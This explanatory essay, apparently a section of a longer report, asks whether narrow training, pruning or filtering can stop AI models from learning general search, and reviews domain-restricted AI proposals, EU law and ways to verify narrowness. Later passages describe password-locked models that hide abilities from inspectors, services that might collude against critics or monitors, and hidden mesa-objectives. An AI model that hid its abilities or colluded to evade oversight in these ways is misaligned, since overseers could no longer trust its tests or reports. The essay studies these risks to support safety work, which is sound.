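Both filters select text by subject. Rathi and Radford acknowledge that this is an imperfect way to remove all the text that makes a model better at medicine. Some text might improve a model's medical ability without containing medical knowledge. Selecting by subject worked well in their experiments because medicine has its own vocabulary and facts.

Search has no distinctive vocabulary that a filter could look for. A detective story may rule out suspects one by one, a cook may consider several replacements for a missing ingredient, and people on a forum may test possible causes of a broken boiler. A keyword list would miss most of these passages, and a filter broad enough to catch them might leave little worth training on.

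The filtered models also kept abilities that work across subjects. They did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them biology questions along with passages containing the answers. Finding an answer in a passage isn't planning, and neither team tested for search. But filtering is attractive as protection against misuse because it didn't reduce performance in other areas, and that result gives no reason to think it removed any general way of solving problems.

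Filtering has also been less successful against general tendencies. When other researchers removed toxic text from pretraining data, their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as toxicity that don't depend on particular facts. Search is an ability rather than a tendency, but it can also develop from many kinds of text, so if their explanation is right, search should be hard to filter out.

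Another approach, suggested by Rathi and Radford, is to estimate how much each piece of text contributes to a capability and filter on that estimate. A developer could in principle apply this to planning, but would first need a model that plans and a test that separates planning from knowledge of the subjects being planned for. The influential passages might also be spread throughout the training data. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models may learn even a filtered skill from the few examples that slip through.

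Filtering can still limit what a search achieves. A planner must predict the results of its actions, so a model that knows nothing about laboratories will make poor plans for working in one. This partly serves the weaker aim of narrow training, because the search works less well outside the permitted subjects, even though nothing confines it to them. The protection weakens if the model can look things up. None of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tried, including filtering combined with circuit breaking, withstood an attack that used both further training and passages containing the answers.

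### Leaving out people

A developer could instead remove text by and about people, to keep a model from learning methods of predicting them that it could also use to optimize. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that predicting human behaviour might require a process resembling human judgement, including something like motives for choosing one action over another. For example, to predict an engineer's next design accurately, a model may need to compare the designs the engineer is likely to consider.

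In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant agree that modelling people makes unintended agents inside a system more likely, but they think the increase is small. They worry more that it makes a system's work harder for people to check. Suppose an AI system designs a city's transport network and the planners like the result. If the system knows nothing about what planners like, their approval is fairly good evidence that the design works. If it has a detailed model of their judgement, the design may be better at pleasing them than at serving the city. A good model of people would also make it easier for the system to manipulate them.

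Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) includes a training scheme of this kind, called STEM AI. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering or mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure that it was not thinking about anything else. An AI without a detailed model of human behaviour should be much less able to deceive people.

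The proposal allows that such a model might still search. Hubinger thought that the most capable STEM systems would probably still have goals that conflicted with people's interests. Restricting a model's reasoning to science would not be enough, because the model could create other models that reasoned about the outside world. He saw two options: preventing mesa-optimization altogether, or making sure that any mesa-optimizer was myopic, meaning that it did not pursue results beyond its immediate task. He hoped that either would be easier in a system without models of humans.

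He also accepted that the system would be considerably less useful. A STEM system might cure diseases or develop new materials, and he thought the economic gains could exceed those from any other form of advanced AI. But it could not help align later systems with human wishes, because that would require thinking about people. It might even speed up the development of more powerful AI without making that AI safer.

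### Search in mathematics and code

Mathematics is a poor training subject for a developer who wants to keep a model from learning search. At each step of a proof there are many possible next steps, most of which don't help, and every theorem is a new problem. Chess and Go have the same variety and branching, which make search useful in those games.

The Sokoban agent learned to search without any data from people. Leaving out human behaviour may remove one source of search, but training on hard planning problems can be enough to produce it.

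A system that proves theorems might also learn a more general kind of search than the Sokoban agent did, because its user can set any statement in its formal language as a goal, whereas the agent only had to put boxes on targets. People can write many practical problems, such as planning hospital rotas and delivery routes, as mathematical ones, so a capable search procedure for mathematics could be useful well outside mathematics if someone translated the problems.

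Code raises a further difficulty because public collections of it contain search programs, including route planners, chess programs and many versions of A*. A model that learns to predict what these programs do may have to carry out some of their steps. Nobody seems to have tested how much this contributes to a language model's own planning.

Mathematics and code also contain information about people. Programmers leave comments, and mathematicians choose problems that interest them. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even abstract puzzles contain some information about whoever designed them. They suggest that an AI trained in a virtual world built by a program would be much less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video.

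Generating problems with a program is a good way to keep people out of the data, but it also makes an almost unlimited variety of problems easy to produce, which works against narrow training. The Sokoban levels and the 400 puzzle environments of Zeng and colleagues both came from programs. A developer who generates data this way has to limit the variety separately, or choose a task that requires little planning, such as predicting the shape of a protein.

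### Cutting down a trained model

If a narrow model is hard to train directly, a developer can train a broad one and then remove the parts a particular job doesn't need. Michaud and colleagues tested this by pruning, or deleting neurons or other components from a trained network.

Their basic method deletes each neuron in turn and measures how much the average error on the wanted task changes. It then removes the neurons whose deletion changes the error least and trains the remaining network for a while to recover lost performance. Testing every neuron takes too long in large models, so the researchers estimate each neuron's importance from the gradient, which training also uses to update the parameters.

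They also tried preparing a network for pruning by training it on the wanted task with an added penalty,

R(θ) = Σ_g √(Σ_{i∈g} θᵢ²),

where each group g contains the parameters belonging to one neuron. Suppose two parameters have the values 3 and 4. If they belong to the same neuron, the penalty is 5. If they belong to different neurons, it is 7. Ordinary weight decay, which adds up the squares, gives 25 in both cases. The group penalty therefore encourages the network to concentrate its work in a few neurons and let the others shrink to zero.

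The researchers tried this on a version of their parity puzzle with two composite tasks, one to keep and one to remove. Without the penalty, they pruned networks as far as they could while preserving the wanted task. A little more training could often bring back some of the unwanted task, though this varied greatly with the network's random starting point. After 10,000 steps with the penalty, they could prune further. The unwanted task then did not come back at any level of pruning, so pruning had removed the skill from this small network rather than hidden it.

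### Pruning compared with starting again

The main alternative is distillation, in which a new, smaller network learns to imitate a larger one's outputs. Michaud and colleagues compared it with pruning and with ordinary training from scratch, first on a network that recognised handwritten digits. The goal was to recognise only the even digits, with at least 97% accuracy. Pruned networks needed fewer examples for a given size and also worked at smaller sizes. The other two methods could not consistently reach 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

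The researchers then pruned a Llama language model with about 1 billion parameters to specialise it in predicting Python code. For the same amount of data and the same final size, pruning followed by further training gave better results than distilling a new model or training one from scratch. Here, pruning without the group penalty and then repairing the damage was more efficient than using the penalty.

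These comparisons measure efficiency and exclude the compute used to train the broad model. They also don't show whether the pruned models were narrow, because Michaud and colleagues did not test the digit network on odd digits or the language model on anything but Python. A pruned model might be smaller but keep many of its other abilities.

One result makes it quite plausible that language models don't use some neurons for Python and others for everything else. After further training, models pruned at random did about as well on Python as models pruned according to each component's importance. If the neurons had been divided that way, choosing which ones to keep should have helped.

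### Why skills are hard to cut out

Training normally doesn't push a network to keep its skills in separate places. Several skills can use the same neuron, and one skill can depend on many neurons. Researchers often explain this with superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns.

For instance, two neurons could represent three features as directions on a clock face, at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock. One neuron records the horizontal position and the other the vertical. Deleting the horizontal neuron makes 4 and 8 indistinguishable, and deleting the vertical one erases 12. Neither deletion removes 4 alone. The same problem arises in language models, which have vastly more features and neurons.

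Search may be even harder to separate if many skills use it. Pruning keeps whatever reduces errors on the wanted task, and Nainani and colleagues found that some Python problems benefit from planning. Pruning a model for Python would therefore tend to preserve its planning mechanisms and might remove facts about Roman history first.

Researchers have located a search mechanism more precisely in the Sokoban agent, but wiping the channels that held its routes also made it much worse at the game. If a task depends on planning, even removing only the search mechanism would reduce performance unless something else took over the planning.

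### Confining a skill during training

Developers can avoid some of this difficulty by choosing which parameters will learn a skill before training begins. In gradient routing, a method from 2024, they reserve some of a network's parameters for an unwanted skill and update only those parameters when the training data involve that skill. After training, they delete the reserved parameters.

The word-by-word filter that lets a model read medical text without learning to predict it is similar to gradient routing, except that the medical tokens change no parameters. Both methods need labels, but gradient routing may tolerate incomplete ones. Rathi and Radford explain that a network could in principle learn from a few weakly labeled examples which other examples belong with the labeled ones, and use the reserved parameters for those too.

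Search is again hard to isolate because examples that teach it could come from almost anywhere. If a developer routes only mathematical proofs to the reserved parameters, the rest of the network can still learn to plan from detective stories. If the developer routes everything that involves planning, deleting those parameters may make the model much less useful.

Another method first suppresses an unwanted skill in a trained model and then trains a new model to imitate its outputs. The new model does not inherit the traces of the skill that remain hidden in the first. Rathi and Radford, as well as O'Brien and colleagues, cite experiments from 2025 in which this worked about as well as training only on harmless data, or made the suppression more durable, though those models had at most 500 million parameters. The method depends on what the first model does rather than on the subject of a text,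 so it might work better against search than a keyword filter would. But it needs a first model that performs well without planning. If that model's good answers depend on planning, the new model may have to learn to plan to copy them.

### Small models that reason but know little

Some developers want a small model that reasons well, stores few facts and looks up the rest. Such a model would be cheap to run, and its developers could update its information without retraining it. However, it would discard factual knowledge and keep the reasoning ability that concerns anyone trying to prevent general-purpose search.

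The Hierarchical Reasoning Model is an extreme example, since it has no general knowledge. Its trouble with nearly finished Sudokus suggests that leaving out facts doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning general. The variety of the training problems probably matters more, as it did for Zeng and colleagues. But their models had already had broad pretraining, so their results don't show how little a model can know and still reason well in many fields.

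The Llama model benefited from worked examples with wrong answers, which is some evidence that habits of reasoning can develop separately from correct knowledge. Nobody has yet shown that the two can be fully separated in a large model.

Filtering a subject out of the pretraining data moves a model towards this design in that subject, since the model can still use facts that a passage supplies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could therefore give only trusted users access to a database of sensitive information. This would work only while the company controlled the model, because anyone with their own copy could give it the same documents.

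## How do proposals for domain-restricted AI use the idea?

Few proposals for domain-restricted AI depend on narrow training to keep a model from learning to search. Some supporters expect a useful system to search and want to confine the search to one task. Others would leave training broad and restrict what the finished system can do, how people use it or how far it acts on its own. The plans found inside the Sokoban agent therefore count against the idea that training on a single game prevents search, but not against proposals such as requiring a person to approve every move.

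### Many bounded services

Hubinger and colleagues took the idea of many separate AI services from Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) disputes the assumption that very capable AI has to be a single agent with its own goals. He expects a growing collection of services, such as translating text, designing machine parts or driving cars. One service would develop new ones, so the collection could eventually take on any task, although no single system in it could.

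His safety argument is mainly that optimising a system for one task removes whatever doesn't help with that task. For example, a translation system that can also plan car journeys is wasting parameters and computation. If developers penalise computation heavily enough during training, the system should lose the means for modelling, planning and searching outside its task. The penalty can exceed the actual cost of computation, because its purpose is to shape the system.

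Drexler is pursuing the weaker aim of narrow training, since a route-planning service would still search for routes. His argument also requires objectives that are limited in space, time and scope. "Make this company as much money as possible" has no such limits, and optimising harder for it could produce a planner that considers almost anything.

He adds two other ways to limit a service. Developers can withhold information, since a system can't use facts that were missing from both its training and its inputs, except the few it can infer. Nobody could work out the contents of a Wikipedia article from physics alone, for example. Developers can also give a system an efficient outside tool during training, so that it doesn't need to develop the same ability internally. A delivery service with access to a standard path-finding program might never learn to find paths itself, and its developers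 could see each time it used the program. Hubinger and colleagues suggested hand-written search for a similar reason.

Drexler thinks a bounded task can require broad knowledge. A good translator has to know something about law, sport and chemistry, and developers train translation systems on text about many subjects. He argues that translation is still a bounded task because the system only turns one text into another.

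Translation has since become a difficult example for Drexler. In 2024, a general language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came first in most language pairs at WMT, the main annual machine translation competition. The same model could plan a journey, which he had said an efficient translation system would never do. His argument assumes that abilities outside the task require more resources than they are worth. In language models, many abilities seem to improve one another, and developers can spread the cost of one long training run over many uses.

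A general model can be cheaper than a set of specialists if its training cost is spread over enough tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that training a specialist from scratch costs 10 units, training a general model costs 1,000 and adapting the general model to one task costs 1. For k tasks, the specialists cost 10k and the general model costs 1,000 + k, so the general model is cheaper when there are more than 111 tasks. Drexler mentions the criticism that a system built from many specialised parts would be expensive to develop, and replies that engineers already build complex products by combining components.

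In 2023, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, whereas language models were a single general technology that could provide many. He still thought his picture fitted, because developers adapt general models to focused roles. However, developers narrow the role of such a service only after broad pretraining, and nothing in its training has pushed the model to drop off-task planning to save resources.

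### Can developers train for one task at a time?

Richard Ngo's report *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) contrasts two routes to very capable AI, which helps in judging how much a collection of specialised systems could do. On the task-based route, developers train systems separately for each task. Ngo compares this with electricity, which is useful almost everywhere but needs a purpose-built device for each use. On the generalisation-based route, a system learns broad abilities from some tasks and then handles new ones with little or no further training. People generalise this way when they write software or run airlines, which humans did not evolve to do.

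Ngo expects the task-based route to work well where developers can collect a lot of data or run many trials. He expects it to struggle with a job like chief executive, because a system can't practice by running a company from start to finish a million times, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and the job mixes many kinds of problem. A system that did the job well would have to use abilities it had learned elsewhere.

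Drexler would divide a company's work among separate services. These could forecast sales, draft contracts and compare sites for a factory, while a person chose among their suggestions. This keeps the long-term planning with the person, but the company can work only as fast as that person can decide. The disadvantage may be small if competitors accept the same limit, but it could be very large if they let a general system make the decisions.

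The choice between these routes also affects how likely a model is to learn search. A task-based developer can ask, for each task, whether memorised responses or direct calculation would be enough. A generalisation-based developer needs a model that can handle unanticipated problems, which is where Hubinger and colleagues expect search to be most useful.

### Tools under human control

The idea of tool AI is older than either report. Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell, used Google Maps as his example in 2012. The program searches for the best route and displays it, but the driver decides whether to follow it.

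Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, classifies AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability in "Engineering the future," a chapter of his 2025 online essay *Keep The Future Human*. He would prohibit systems that are strong in all three until their developers can guarantee their safety. He would manage systems strong in two with great care, and he worries least about those strong in only one.

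| Example | Autonomous | General | Highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program that bids in auctions | Yes | No | No |
| A small language model | No | Yes | No |
| AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program | No | No | Yes |

AlphaGo combines neural networks with a powerful search procedure, yet Aguirre puts it among the least problematic systems. His proposal depends on limiting where a search can operate, or on requiring a person to approve its recommendations, rather than on preventing search. Narrow training is one way to keep generality low, but a broadly trained model that only answers questions could also satisfy his definition.

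He asks for safeguards beyond a human veto. If a system acts on its own, he wants its developers to state the probability of a given failure and justify that figure, as aircraft engineers do. He also hopes for mathematical proofs that, for example, a person can always switch the system off. Researchers can currently prove such properties only for fairly short programs.

Keep The Future Human also calls for hard global limits to hold AI's general capability at about the human level. These would include caps on the computation used to train a model and on how fast it runs. Such caps limit how powerful any search can become, but they don't distinguish between narrow and broad training.

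Aguirre accepts that cures for some diseases would take longer. He argues that waiting is still worthwhile, because people could build more general systems later if they found a safe way, but might not be able to reverse a disaster. He also concedes that narrow systems can have weaknesses that an opponent can exploit. In 2023, for example, an amateur Go player, Kellin Pelrine, beat a superhuman Go program in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to attack it. The strategy involved slowly surrounding a group of stones and would not have fooled a decent human player.

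Microsoft's proposal is closer to a restriction on use. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, rejects pursuing an unlimited and highly autonomous system. He wants systems that solve particular problems, tend to be domain-specific and stay under human control. His examples include medical diagnosis and clean energy research, but also a personal AI companion, which would have to talk about almost anything.

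A "domain-specific" system may still use a model with general training, as the medical example shows. Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, directs a language model to play several doctors who suggest diagnoses, order tests and challenge one another. Microsoft tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Its most accurate version, using OpenAI's general model o3, diagnosed 85.5% of them correctly, while practising doctors who had no access to colleagues or reference books averaged 20%.

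The system works only on medicine, but the model inside it was pretrained broadly and can write poems and plan holidays. Microsoft therefore gives up very little capability and gets little of the protection that narrow training is meant to provide. Suggesting diagnoses, checking them and choosing one is also a search, although the people who wrote the instructions can see how it works.

### Broad knowledge without goals

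Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose nearly the reverse of narrow training in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would learn as much as possible about the world, including about people, a subject the STEM AI proposal would leave out. It would have no goals of its own and almost no means of acting.

The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the available observations, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. Each answer is a probability that reflects how well the competing theories fit the evidence. A doctor might ask how likely a drug is to damage the liver, and the system would report a probability without trying to influence the doctor's decision.

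Bengio and colleagues also want to use the Scientist AI to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action causes serious harm, and a separate rule would block the action if the estimate exceeded a limit, for example one in 10,000.

This proposal allows the model to search, and finding good theories among the enormous number of possible ones probably requires a great deal of search. The safety argument is about the aim of that search. Many different goals can fit the same training record, as the agents that ran past the coin showed, but a question about probability has one correct answer given the evidence and the initial assumptions. Bengio and colleagues therefore hope that more training will bring the system closer to that answer instead of leaving its objective open.

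Whether training a large network will produce such a system is uncertain. A network could give accurate probabilities on everything its developers check and still contain some other objective. People could also turn an honest predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, so their proposal also needs restrictions on who uses the system and what it connects to. The main drawback is that a Scientist AI couldn't work independently, so people could use it for advice on an experiment but couldn't leave it to run a laboratory.

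Drexler and Bengio agree that an AI system can have broad knowledge and still be safe. Drexler relies on a bounded task to keep the system from using that knowledge for anything else, while Bengio relies on the system having no goals. A developer who accepts either argument has much less reason to narrow the training data.

### Specialisation for performance

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, recommended specialised systems in February 2026 because they expect such systems to perform better. One of their arguments is that, in the worst case, the time needed to find a plan grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could finish. A specialist avoids much of this growth by considering fewer situations, goals and actions.

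Narrowing the domain can reduce the computation that search requires. Suppose a planner looks six steps ahead. With ten possible actions at each step, there are a million sequences to check. If specialisation reduces the choice to four actions, there are only 4,096, which a computer can check in a moment.

A domain restriction that reduces the need for search can also make search more practical. The 2019 toy model captures only the reduced need. Sokoban's few actions and simple rules may have made planning easier to learn than it would be in a hospital.

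Goldfeder and colleagues want specialists that still begin with an ability to plan and broad knowledge learned from unlabelled data. They also suggest combining specialists into larger systems, with coordination designed by engineers. The result might look like Drexler's collection of services from the outside, but its parts would have been built to adapt and plan, abilities Drexler hoped to limit.

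### What counts as narrow in law?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, regardless of how its provider puts it on the market. Legislators can't base the definition on whether a model has learned general-purpose search, because no inspector could apply that test.

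Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a model probably counts as general-purpose if its training used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. The Commission singles out language because people use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, so a model that can generate it can probably do many tasks.

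A model for playing chess, forecasting the weather or sharpening images fails the second half of this test, even if its training used ten times the threshold. A large model that only transcribes speech passes both halves because it produces text, but the Commission still treats it as narrow, since transcription is one task. The numerical test is only an indication, and the classification depends on what the model can actually do. The Commission expects to revise the threshold as technology changes.

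These rules treat restrictions on use and restrictions on training differently. If a railway company limits a general language model to questions about timetables, the model is still legally a general one, because the definition ignores how a provider markets it. If the company fine-tunes the model, the original developer usually remains responsible for the general model. The company takes on a model provider's duties for its modification only if the modification used more than about a third of the computation of the original training. Fine-tuning for one field rarely uses close to that much.

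The law is not meant to prevent search, however. Its rules for general-purpose models don't cover a chess model that plans twenty moves ahead, but they may cover a chatbot that never plans. Models outside those rules can still be subject to other parts of the AI Act. For instance, a narrow system for selecting job applicants can count as high-risk because of its use.

Drafts of international agreements face the same problem, but the stakes are higher because a party that broke the rules might gain a great deal. In 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty to prevent anyone from building superintelligence prematurely. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those between 10²² and 10²⁴. An international body could authorise exceptions in fields it considered safe, such as self-driving cars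 and medical technology.

A limit on computation makes the treaty easier to enforce, but some narrow models would exceed that limit. ESM3, a protein-design model that the company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Under the draft it would need an exception, while a smaller language model with much broader abilities might need only monitoring. Narrow models can also be dangerous, because a model that designs useful proteins may help someone design harmful ones. Officials granting exceptions would have to consider the subject of a model's training as well as its breadth.

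### Search by a combination of services

A collection of narrow services can search even if none of them does so alone. For example, a freight company might have one service that suggests changes to a delivery plan, a second that predicts a plan's cost and arrival time, and a third that scores a plan against the customer's instructions. A short program calls the first service for suggestions, keeps the plan with the highest score, and repeats the process until the score stops rising. The first service might rely entirely on memorised suggestions, and the other two only make predictions, but together they construct options and pick one by a criterion.

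Customers can also give this search new goals by changing the instructions. If the company added services for finance, recruitment and advertising, the same short program could plan for a much wider range of goals. The system as a whole could then do general-purpose search, even though narrow training had kept the individual models from learning it.

Drexler accepts part of this objection. He warns that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and says there is no clear line between agents and other systems. He calls for more research on how to avoid such behaviour. His own method for getting trustworthy answers has the parts of a search, since some systems propose solutions, others criticise them, and a choice follows.

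One reply is that people write the program that connects the services, so they know where the search happens, which criterion it uses and when it stops, and they can record every option it considers. This avoids much of the inner alignment problem, because no base optimizer has chosen a hidden objective for the whole system. Aguirre relies on the same advantage when he proposes combining tools into a general and highly capable system. None of the tools would come close to general human-level ability, and people would monitor the exchanges between them.

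The services could still cooperate in ways nobody intended. Drexler thinks this would be easiest with a few similar systems that deal with one another repeatedly and can see everything the others do. So he would use many different systems, keep their training and information separate, have some check the others' work for faults, and leave them no memory from one problem to the next. Any honest critic could then expose a deceptive answer. Developers could also monitor which services a system calls on. For example, questions about refrigeration are reasonable from a program that organises food production, but a request for help making nerve poisons should raise an alarm.

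These precautions are weaker when the services are all versions of one language model. A proposer and a critic with the same pretraining may share the same blind spots, and perhaps the same unwanted objective. Giving them different instructions does not give them the separate histories that Drexler asks for. Training the whole collection together on its final results would weaken the precautions further, because the base optimizer could then select for any signals between services that improved the score. The collection would become more like a single large network.

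Search can also be dangerous when it is visible. If a system's owner gives it a harmful goal, planning well will help it achieve that goal, even if its program clearly records each step. Drexler counts misuse by people with bad intentions among the main risks of AI services, and training the parts narrowly does little to prevent it if anyone can connect them.

### Would people choose the restricted system?

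Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that competition would work against tool AI. Part of his argument is economic: requiring a person to approve every action slows the system down. A trading program that had to wait for a broker's consent would lose to one that bought and sold by itself within milliseconds. Companies that let their systems act would therefore tend to beat those that used them only for advice.

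His other argument is that acting improves a system's abilities. An agent can choose which data to collect, which experiment to run next and how long to work on a hard question, while a tool has to learn from whatever people give it. The agent may therefore become better than the tool even at answering questions. Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning fit this argument fairly well, since they partly decide which steps to take and when to check their work.

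Both arguments are mainly about autonomy, and neither requires a system to be general. A trading program can be fast and independent even if it can only trade, so a narrow agent could satisfy much of the demand that Gwern describes. The pressure to build broad systems comes more from convenience. An office manager would probably prefer one assistant that can book travel, read a contract and correct a spreadsheet to three that can't share information, and a developer can sell the same assistant to everybody.

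Drexler replies that customers pay for results, such as a diagnosis or a completed car journey, and don't care whether a general agent produced them. He also thinks central development has practical advantages. A company can combine the experience of thousands of cars, train an improved driving system and test it before release. Cars that each learned only from their own journeys would improve more slowly, and nobody could test every version. These are good reasons to prefer stable products to systems that rewrite themselves, but weaker reasons to prefer narrow products, because a company can also train a general model centrally and test it before release.

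Some customers want results with no natural boundary, such as more money, and may let an agent try anything that is legal or seems unlikely to be caught. Drexler says that agents built to make money without limits would present particularly difficult problems. The owner of such an agent would get the benefit while other people bore much of the risk, so individual choices would not lead to the level of restriction that everyone might prefer. Aguirre proposes changing those choices through law, for instance by limiting computation and holding developers of autonomous, general and highly capable systems strictly liable.

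International competition makes such laws harder to pass. A government may fear that its rivals will ignore the limits, or will let military AI systems make decisions faster than its own officers can. Narrow systems with enough autonomy could be fast too, but a system that has information about the whole situation may coordinate its responses better than several that each cover only part of it. An agreement can reduce this fear only if each side can check what the other has built.

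### Checking narrowness from outside

Testing alone can't show that a model is narrow. Suppose a model displays an unwanted ability on one in every 1,000 requests of a certain kind. An inspector who tries 1,000 such requests at random has about a 37% chance of never seeing it, since 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ is roughly 0.37. Inspectors can improve their chances by choosing tests that target the ability, but only if they have thought to look for it.

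A developer could also hide abilities on purpose. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to perform badly unless a request contained a password. The models would have looked weak in ordinary tests without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good examples often restored the hidden ability, so an inspector who could retrain the models would have had a much better chance of discovering it than one who could only send requests over the internet.

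Inspectors could examine the training instead. This fits Drexler's argument that a system can't use information it never received, because a complete record of a model's training data would show the limits of what it could have learned. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) describe a way to check such a record. The developer hands over the data, the training program and copies of the model saved at intervals. The inspector repeats selected parts of the training to check that they lead from one copy to the next, and also tests whether each copy has memorized recent examples especially well, as networks normally do. The developer would have to reveal valuable secrets to the inspector, and someone would have to make sure no additional training took place elsewhere.

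These checks would show which domain a model was trained in, but not whether it had learned to search there. The Sokoban agent's training records would have listed only levels of one simple game, and would not have shown that the agent planned. A rule limiting a model's training to Sokoban is therefore much easier to enforce than a rule against planning.
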